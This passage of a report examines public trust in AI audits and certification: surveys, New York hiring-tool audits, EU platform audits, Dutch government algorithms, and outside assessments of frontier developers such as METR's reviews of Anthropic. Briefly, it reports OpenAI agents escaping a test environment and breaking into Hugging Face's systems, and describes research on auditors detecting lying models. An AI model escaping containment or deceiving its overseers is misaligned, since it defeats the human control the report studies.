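| Bias audit | Low | Jargon, with no clear idea of what it involves |
| Formal verification | Low | An official process, but a vague one |
| Trusted third party | Low | Perhaps an independent body, perhaps a business |

Accreditation means that someone has checked the certifier, but the few respondents who said they understood the term took it to mean certification. A vendor that advertises an "accredited certificate" may therefore earn no more trust than one with an ordinary certificate, even though accredited certificates are more reliable.

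Participants cared more about who issues a certificate than about how the certifier reaches its decision. They wanted to know whether the certifier stood to profit from AI and whether it had the relevant expertise. They doubted that developers could judge their own products, and some doubted that the government was competent to certify AI. A certifier's independence and expertise are worth asking about, but they don't show how often it rejects a product.

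Respondents preferred a certified product to one from a certified professional. They liked a product from a "certified AI company" least, because they assumed the company would be checking itself. That assumption is often wrong, but their caution is reasonable because a company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't cover its products.

Most participants didn't know that AI could be biased and struggled to see how technology could treat job applicants unfairly. Even those who understood the risk doubted that anyone could test for it, because testers have prejudices of their own. The public might therefore be slow to demand fairness testing, the one check that would help a rejected applicant.

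### How wording and answer options change the results

Third-party assurance may have come last in the global survey because of its wording. The statement that a system "is assured by an independent third party" combines two expressions that focus group participants found unfamiliar or unclear. Gallup's plainer phrase, "independent experts", came first. If the wording explains the difference, the 74% understates the demand for auditors. Researchers could test this by giving each wording to half the respondents.

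Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose from. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*, supporters of White House testing outnumber opponents by 20 to 1. Yet when Gallup listed the government alongside independent experts and companies, only 48% chose it. The two polls asked different questions, but people often approve of a proposal on its own even when they prefer an alternative.

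People can also support several options when a survey lets them. In the global survey, 64% wanted a dedicated, independent AI regulator, 65% wanted the industry to regulate AI, and 76% wanted international law to do so. Verasight recorded all its respondents as supporting or opposing third-party review, and none as unsure. Between 33% and 56% said they didn't know when other questions in the same poll offered that answer.

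Individuals also change their opinions, although national averages can stay steady. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 Americans twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for new data centres nearby, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI changed only slightly, from 65% to 68%. Annenberg didn't repeat its question about who should lead on regulation, but opinions on that may be even less settled, given how many people had none.

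### Comparison with the experiments

In both surveys and experiments, people place little value on companies checking their own AI. In Gallup's question about testing, almost twice as many people chose independent experts as chose companies, and people in a 2026 survey experiment valued an external audit more than a company's audit of itself. In both kinds of study, people also ranked audits below measures that an individual can use. A right to appeal mattered about twice as much to American job seekers as a bias audit, and people in the global survey were more likely to want human intervention than third-party assurance. Unfamiliar wording can't fully explain this pattern, because the job seekers read about an "independent bias audit" and chose between complete hiring systems.

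Consumers in an online experiment approved of government certifiers most, but Gallup's respondents preferred independent experts to the government by 24 points. One likely reason is that the experiment was about certifying AI and the survey was about testing it. People may want experts to do the technical work and a public body to give official approval, as happens with medicines in many countries.

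Surveys and experiments differ most on how much checks would raise trust. Three-quarters of people say third-party assurance would make them more willing to trust an AI system, but two of the label experiments, including the one on robo-advisers, found no general rise in trust. The British experiment on hiring software came closer to the survey answers, since a label clearly raised trust.

People may also misjudge when a certificate would sway them. In the focus groups, they said they didn't need one for low-risk AI, such as face recognition that unlocks a phone, and that one wouldn't be enough for self-driving cars. But in the British experiment, a label raised trust in a music recommender about as much as in hiring software. For the riskiest uses, many in the focus groups said they would wait until they had seen other people use the product. That prediction fits the experiments better,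 since experience of a system affected trust more than its certificate did.

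## Audits on the public record: hiring tools, online platforms and government systems

Most people who tell pollsters that an outside check would raise their trust in AI have probably never read an AI audit. Since 2023, a New York City law has produced public audits of hiring tools, and an EU law has produced public audits of large online platforms. Several governments have also begun to publish lists of the algorithms they use. These records show what auditors concluded and sometimes what happened next, but they contain very little about whether the public noticed.

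### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

Local Law 144 requires New York employers that use certain automated hiring tools to post a bias audit every year. In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students look for these audits and for the notice that tells candidates about the tool. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

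| Employers searched | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers posted both documents. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

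The 5% rate may understate compliance, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool influences decisions enough for the law to apply. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, may still be waiting for an auditor, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, which may be an effect of the law that wouldn't appear in a count of audits.

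Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, but a low one on a public website could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination. An employer that posted nothing for a year would risk at most $547,500 in city fines, and a discrimination case can cost much more. One employer had taken its audit down before the students started looking, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. Auditors have also told researchers about clients who paid for an audit and never posted it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. This could be because the tools are fair or because employers publish only flattering audits.

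### What the posted audits contain

The most thorough study of the audits is *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). The team spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, including audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Eleven organisations did the audits, and three of them (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced more than half of the reports. Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

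In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is a much higher share than nine ratios out of 386, but it counts audits rather than individual ratios. A single audit may report dozens of ratios, for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two, and one low ratio is enough to include the audit in the 53%. The later collection is also larger.

Readers can learn little from many of the ratios about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors combine records from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can post an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to include results from the same analyses of tools sold by HireVue. If the rejected applicant had applied to one of these companies, she couldn't have learned from its audit how its cut-off affected people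 like her.

About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants' records, which the law allows when there are too few real records. Some of the test data was randomly generated scores, and in another case every group had exactly the same selection rate. An audit of random scores can't detect bias in a hiring tool, but it can still be lawful because the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

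Missing information is the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several, more applicants had missing information than complete information. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. In the very unlikely case that everyone with missing information belonged to a single group and the tool had rejected all of them, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that these applicants were spread across groups like everyone else, 28% could still have been below 0.8.

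One auditor also gave tools a "pass" on various standards, even when it lacked demographic information for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it failed a tool on anything. It may have failed some in unpublished audits, but applicants who see only passes have little reason to change their minds about the tools.

Employers don't seem to have kept up the yearly audits either. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023.

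### A regulator that waited for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce it. The department preferred an "education-first approach" and had not received many complaints.

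An audit of the department by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, suggests one reason why. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Few job seekers would have known they had anything to complain about.

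The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. The department would have had to investigate to confirm these violations, but the large gap suggests that its reviewers didn't know what to look for. They had not used the city's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

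Wright and colleagues had described enforcement as dependent on complaints, because the law gave the department no power to look for violations. In the audit, however, the Comptroller concluded that the department could act on its own initiative but rarely did.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to fix the handling of complaints, check whether employers renew their audits, and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. But it declined to study why it got so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had found. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak argument because the department had found one problem where others found 17. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and would benefit from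 stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities. The firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. Employers therefore have more reason to expect an investigation than they did in 2025. Repeating the Cornell search would show whether more of them now post audits.

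In New York, reporting was the most visible failure among the four links between an audit and warranted trust, because employers could keep an audit private with little risk. Access was also uneven, since some auditors worked with invented or pooled data. There is hardly any evidence that the audits changed anything, apart from the employer that stopped using its tools for jobs in the city. Job seekers have to find an audit before they can believe it, and even the trained students often failed to find one in half an hour. Only 31% of the documents the students thought might be audits were audits.

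### What platform auditors concluded

The EU's platform audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA) avoid the problem of null compliance. The European Commission names the services that must have an audit, so anyone can see when one is missing. Nineteen services published their first reports in late 2024. The second round, a year later, covered 23 services, and all but Temu and the pornography site XNXX had published by early December 2025, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026).

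Auditors give a separate opinion on each duty under the act.

| Opinion on a duty | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

A single negative opinion makes the overall result negative. In the first round, every service except Wikipedia received at least one negative opinion, and in the second, 19 services got a negative overall result. A newspaper could therefore accurately report either that nearly every platform failed its audit or that platforms met most of their duties.

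Nearly all of these auditors failed their client on something, which counts against the simplest complaint about auditors paid by the company they audit, that they never fail a client. KPMG, an accounting firm that carries out some of the audits, reports that duties on content moderation drew the most negative opinions in the second round. Platforms also still had trouble with their terms and conditions, systems for reporting illegal content, and transparency reports. Auditors can check many of these duties against fairly specific rules.

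The reason for the fall in negative opinions is less clear. Gjorgjiev and colleagues, who work for KPMG, see measurable improvements in compliance. Platforms probably fixed some problems, since the law requires them to respond to their auditors' recommendations. But the second round also included four new services, and auditors and platforms had had a year to settle on criteria both could accept. Someone independent would have to recheck the same duties on the same platforms to separate these explanations.

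### Opinions on the largest risks

The DSA's most ambitious duties are to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports on these duties. Auditors mostly checked that a platform had a documented process and that its paperwork was in order. They rarely judged whether the platform had identified the right risks or done enough to reduce them.

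A platform must assess its risks before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. None of the three recommendations named a feature that should have been assessed but wasn't. To name one, the auditors would have had to decide what counts as critical. Michael Power criticised a similar habit in audits of hospitals and universities.

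Only FTI, the consulting firm that audited X, gave negative opinions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation software, advertising and content moderation affected these risks. X said it had assessed the risks of its data practices separately, but couldn't produce the document. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI objected that X treated this policy purely as a safeguard, without considering that the posts might still do harm.

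X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It argued that the Commission was already investigating it, that the duties were still unclear, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the second round, X hired a different firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

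BDO was following the advice of the European Contact Group, a trade group to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. The group recommends that, in many cases, auditors withhold an opinion on duties that the Commission is investigating. In the first round, auditors did so for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The public therefore got no audit opinion on systemic risk at some of the platforms where the Commission had most reason to suspect a problem.

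X's change of auditor doesn't prove that it wanted a more lenient one. The law permits the change, and regular rotation can protect an auditor's independence. But X could predict from the group's published position what BDO would do, and other platforms will have noticed that a company can replace a critical auditor without penalty.

### Whether different auditors would agree

DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors of eight platforms popular with influencers checked the narrow duty to let users declare that a post is advertising. All eight passed, although the auditors understood the duty differently and some checked it much more rigorously than others. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, found a similar problem in audits of recommendation software, where an audit's value depended on which firm did it and how that firm defined the key terms.

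In the second round, the share of duties that received a positive opinion ranged from 35% on one platform to 100% on the pornography site Stripchat. Some of that range must reflect real differences between companies, and some may reflect differences between auditors. Nobody can separate the two, because no two firms audited the same platform in the same year. The closest comparison is X, which two firms audited in successive years, but the second firm declined to answer the most important questions.

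Critics also worry about auditors' business ties to the platforms. EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits, and Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* notes that many of these firms already had relationships with the platforms. EY, for instance, audited Facebook and Instagram under the DSA and also audits the accounts of their owner, Meta. The act allows this because auditing a company's accounts is a separate matter.

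An auditor has a reason to be lenient with a large existing client, as Arthur Andersen had with Enron. There is no direct evidence that this softened the platform audits, and it would be hard to find any because almost every platform used one of the same three firms. Of the two other firms in the first round, FTI wrote the harshest report on systemic risk, while Holistic AI, an AI assurance company that audited Wikipedia, wrote the only report without a negative opinion. Wikipedia sells no advertising and may have had fewer problems.

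### The auditors' defence

The auditors reply that nobody had defined compliance for them. The law requires platforms to take "reasonable" measures against systemic risks, but in 2024 no benchmarks existed for what was reasonable. The audit firm Forvis Mazars had raised this with the Commission while the audit rules were in draft. It wanted one requirement delayed until the 2025 audit round, when it expected platforms and auditors to share an understanding of the criteria.

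This is a good defence of the first round of audits. Failing a platform on a standard the auditor has just made up is not much use to anyone, and the auditor could be sued. It also explains why the same firms gave many negative opinions where the rules were clearer. But without official benchmarks, platforms largely wrote their own, and the auditors applied them. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) does credit the reports that disclosed these benchmarks, since outsiders can then dispute them.

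The defence is weaker for withholding opinions during an investigation. The European Contact Group's stated reason is that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. An auditor could describe the evidence it did see and give an opinion on that basis, as FTI did. Albert suspects the firms are more worried about liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Investigations and appeals can last for years, so a rule meant for an unsettled first round of audits could keep the most important opinions out of many later rounds. The Commission could end the uncertainty by saying whether it accepts the practice, but it had not done so as of December 2025.

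Access and publication worked much better here than in New York. The auditors had a legal right to data and premises, and nearly all the reports appeared on time, although researchers complain that the descriptions of methods and evidence are too vague to check. Change was uneven. Auditors gave fewer negative opinions in the second round, but X faced no penalty when it rejected its auditor's advice. The Commission did fine X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties, but based the fine on its own investigation. No published survey seems to have asked users of these platforms whether they have heard of the audits.

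### Who exposed the Dutch benefits scandal

Governments also use algorithms to make decisions about people, and the Netherlands has the best-documented case of the harm this can do. For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. Parents who made a small mistake often had to repay a whole year's benefit or more, and many went deep into debt.

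From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to help choose which childcare benefit applications its staff would check. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had treated nationality as a risk factor, which was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked high-scoring applications were not told why the score was high. They therefore couldn't have explained the score to a parent. The scandal also resulted from harsh repayment rules that people wrote and applied.

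A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, took up the cases of parents who used one childminding agency, and the National Ombudsman reported on 232 of these families in 2017. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws then kept investigating, as did two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten. None of the people who uncovered this was an algorithm auditor. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

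In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo saying that the authority had acted wrongly in the childminding case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors set the memo aside, and the public learned of it only in 2020. Palmen had access that outsiders lacked, but she could not make anyone act on her advice. An AI ethics officer whose objections are filed and ignored is in the same position.

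A smaller case followed the same course. In 2023, journalists reported that the agency that pays Dutch student grants was accusing students with a migration background of fraud far more often than others. The government then hired the accounting firm PwC to investigate, and PwC confirmed in 2024 that the checks had indirectly discriminated. The minister apologised, and the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. The paid outside auditor did good work that led to real change, but only after press reports had forced the agency to address the question.

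An internal check can also stop a harmful system before it goes into use, as happened in Amsterdam. The city built a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation, tested it for bias, adjusted it and ran a pilot in 2023. There, it wrongly flagged some groups more than others and did no better overall than the city's caseworkers, and the city then dropped it. Few people will hear of a harmful system that never went into use, so this kind of success does little for public trust.

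### The Court of Audit's reviews

After the scandal, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks government spending and performance, began to audit algorithms too. Unlike the firms that audit hiring tools and platforms, it takes no fees from the organisations it examines, and it chooses its own subjects. It also has a legal right to information.

In 2022, the Court examined nine algorithms against basic requirements on responsibility, data quality, privacy, security and ethics. Three met all of them. The other six included software that the police used to predict where crime would occur and had not checked for bias. The Court had picked algorithms that affect citizens or businesses, so the results cannot be used to estimate what share of all government algorithms would pass. It published its criteria and named the organisations responsible.

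In a broader review in October 2024, the Court asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using or trying out, and they listed 433. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use, although such assessments are part of what would justify trust in them. This was two years after the Court's first review and almost four years after the government's resignation.

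The Court can't order a ministry to change or stop using an algorithm. It reports to parliament, which can question ministers and in the end dismiss them. Mark Bovens described this division of labour for public audit offices. In the Court's case, the first two of the four links worked well, and change was slow.

### Public registers of algorithms

In December 2022, the Dutch government opened a national online register in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. They typically describe an algorithm's purpose, the data it uses and how people are involved in the decision. Because public bodies write their own entries, the register resembles a vendor's declaration more than an audit, but it can help auditors and journalists decide which algorithms to examine.

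The Court's 2024 review found that only about 5% of the AI systems organisations reported using were in the register. Registration was not a legal duty at the time, so most of the omissions were legal. The figure is still more informative than the 5% from New York, because the Court could compare the register with a total that nobody has for New York's employers.

Britain has a similar scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which began as a pilot in 2021. The government made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024, through policy rather than law. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with people directly. By January 2025, departments had published only 33 records, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow progress. The number has since grown, but no one can calculate a compliance rate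 to compare with the Dutch one without a count of all the tools that should have a record. The compulsory British scheme seems to have started slowly, much like the voluntary Dutch register, probably because neither carried a penalty.

Some of the most useful information about British systems came from outside the scheme. In December 2024, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a freedom of information request to obtain an internal analysis of software used to look for fraud in claims for welfare advances. The analysis had found that the software treated people differently by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department replied that a human always makes the final decision. Claimants would have learned from a transparency record that the software existed, but not necessarily that it treated them differently.

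New York City's own government has the same difficulty. Its agencies report each year on the algorithmic tools they use, and the March 2026 report listed a record number. But in an August 2026 audit, the state Comptroller criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State (2026). He had already found fault with the city's enforcement of Local Law 144. A year before the August audit, he had also concluded that the state's own agencies lacked an effective framework for governing AI.

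### Whether citizens read the registers

There seems to be no published study of how many ordinary citizens read an algorithm register, or whether its readers trust their government more. Page views alone wouldn't show how many citizens read it, since many visitors are probably officials, researchers and companies.

The designers of the British scheme didn't expect many people to read the records. In 2021, government researchers consulted 36 members of the public, who wanted the technical details to be available mainly so that experts could examine them on everyone's behalf. The standard therefore has a short summary for general readers and a longer section for specialists. For this approach to raise public trust, specialists have to read the records and make their conclusions known. The experiments on explanations also suggest that any gain in trust is likely to be modest, because access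 to a government algorithm raised trust less than reasons that people could understand.

Trust in Dutch politics fell during these years. Statistics Netherlands found that about half of adults trusted the lower house of parliament in 2020 and only a quarter did in 2022, the year the Court of Audit published its first results and the register opened. The scandal, the pandemic and a record delay in forming a government are all possible causes. Some loss of trust was warranted, given what the tax authority had done. If the register had raised trust in 2022, it would have misled people, because most of the systems it was meant to cover had no entry and many had no risk assessment.

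## Outside assessment of the companies that build the most capable models

Assessors of frontier developers rarely have a definite product to test or a formula to apply, as auditors of hiring software in New York do. They may have to judge whether a model could help to build its successor, or whether staff would notice if it misbehaved. Much of the evidence is secret, and no American law yet gives assessors a right to see it, because Illinois's audit duty doesn't start until 2028. Each assessor therefore has to negotiate access with the company.

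### The terms of access

The best-documented negotiations are those of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR usually publishes its terms alongside its findings, and in 2026 the terms varied greatly between assessments.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes some of the tightest terms for an outside assessment. AI agents belonging to OpenAI had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published the only outside investigation of the incident in August. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions chosen in advance.

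Anthropic's terms for outside assessors changed within one autumn. When METR (2026) assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could also edit the summary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. A much deeper assessment followed in November.

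| Assessment in 2026 | What the assessors could see | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident, August | Evidence on seven questions, but no chance to query the main model involved | Redact non-public information |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and the model for 10 working days | Review and edit it |
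| Misalignment at Anthropic, October | The internal risk report | Redact it or veto publication |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review. A veto matters even when a company doesn't use it, because readers can't tell how many reviews were never published, just as nobody can tell how many bias audits are missing in New York. The November terms were better in this respect because METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it.

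### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. If models help build better models, they could gain a dangerous ability before anyone has prepared for it.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 weeks of one person's time. According to METR's own list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw data on computing power, headcount and staff use of AI, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic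 could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to use the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, whose results someone can grade clearly. The main published evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI. The last column below converts each estimate into the number of months that a year of Anthropic's current progress would have taken at the earlier pace.

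| Estimate | Speed compared with before | Earlier progress now made in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it | 24 months (16 to 36) |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | 23 months (18 to 34) |
| Index, under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 months |
| Index, including all developers' models | 1.4 times | 17 months |

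METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, so if the rate doubled, other causes alone would have raised it by about 20%. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not one of those other causes.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and it may lead nowhere. On this question, an assessment by an outsider with the company's data was more useful than the staff's opinions.

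### What Anthropic held back

METR reports that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks that might slow research. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were also commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, since a method for faster research would be valuable to competitors, and publishing it could make it harder for the industry to slow down. But because the same redactions serve both safety and profit,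 outsiders can't tell which was the deciding reason.

Developers also have reason to worry about whether outside assessors can protect their secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that gave them free use of public models, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. The attacks are a good reason to keep the evidence on the developer's own computers, but they have no bearing on what the published report should contain.

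Bot Mutiny reports that METR also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic withdrew the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. This may be worse for readers than a redaction, because an assessor can still take a redacted finding into account, whereas a cancelled check produces no finding. METR did tell readers that the check had been withdrawn.

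### Two versions of a risk report

On the same day, METR published a separate criticism of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, which gave a less definite answer. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from one of the private report's main indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

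METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The public statement accurately reported Anthropic's best guess but left out the doubt, which was what mattered to anyone watching the threshold. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the omission.

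METR had been harsher in May, when it said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject (METR, 2026). Among other problems, the report relied on a survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic gave METR much more access after this criticism, but METR warned in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

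### What an outside reader can conclude

The published numbers support the modest conclusion that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks has sped up, since every estimate in the table is above 1. Even this conclusion depends on scores for unreleased models, which only Anthropic could supply. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

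The numbers are much less informative about the size of the speed-up, since speed-ups of 1.1 and 2.9 would have very different consequences. Readers must rely almost entirely on METR's judgement for AI's share of it. This is trust by proxy, as with a certification label, and it is warranted only if METR is competent and honest.

METR has repeatedly criticised the company that gives it access, so its agreement that the July models posed little risk is informative. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The result also seems to have surprised METR's staff, which makes it less likely that they set out to find it. But nobody has repeated the work, and the team was not unanimous.

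In Gujarat, independent engineers repeated a sample of the pollution readings. Similarly, Anthropic could let a second assessor read the redacted evidence and announce whether it agreed with METR, without publishing more secrets. Another option, which Brundage and colleagues suggest, is to give the public a redacted report and give the full one to the company's board, executives and sometimes a regulator. Mowshowitz would like Congress to see the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

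*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) sets a higher standard. Cotra works for METR but wrote in a personal capacity, about six weeks before the acceleration report. Cotra argues that outsiders will usually have to trust assessors not to lie, but should not also have to trust them to interpret difficult evidence correctly. Publishing the evidence would expose incompetent or overly friendly assessors and let scientists outside the industry help set safety standards. Cotra also thinks that developers' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify, so assessors should focus on producing evidence. The acceleration report fell short of this standard, mainly because of the redactions.

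Most people will hear of such a report only through the news, if at all. AP (2026) summarised its finding as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". This is a fair summary of the main estimate but omits the wide range around it. The finding doesn't show whether Anthropic deserves more trust. A careful reader might think slightly better of the company for giving METR access, and be slightly more cautious about the wording of its public risk reports.

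### Four levels of assurance

Readers could judge an assessment more easily if it came with a statement of how much it could establish. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose.

| Level | What it requires | What the auditor can claim | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | A starting point for all frontier AI |
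| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's word | A broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a review of all relevant systems, processes and risks | Greater confidence about the company as a whole | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to expose deliberate deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

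In January 2026, they placed the best existing practice at AAL-1. METR's acceleration assessment had deeper access than that, but it covered one question rather than the whole company. It also fell far short of AAL-4, because Anthropic could refuse requests and METR relied largely on the company's own records. Nothing suggests that Anthropic deceived METR, but the assessment could not have ruled out deception.

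A level would also need to expire, because developers change their models often. Brundage and colleagues want each report to list the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse automatically when any of those conditions is no longer met.

### How much access is enough

Developers often resist giving auditors more access, and auditors tend to assume that more is better. Goyal and colleagues tested that assumption by varying three resources at once:

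- access, from a model's answers alone to the calculations in its hidden layers
- data, meaning how many questions the auditor can put to the model
- compute, meaning the size of the program that the auditor trains to analyse the results

Researchers simulated thousands of audits with different combinations of data, compute and access to the model, and measured how well each combination performed. In the first task, the auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of various sizes for this task. More data and compute helped the auditor more than deeper access did.

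The second task was to catch a developer that cheats by reporting the model's response to a different input. Access was decisive, and the early hidden layers, those closest to the input, helped most. In the third task, the auditor had to detect lies told by four large language models. Seeing one hidden layer helped a lot, but seeing more added little. More compute helped when the auditor faced kinds of lies it had not trained on, but more access did not always help.

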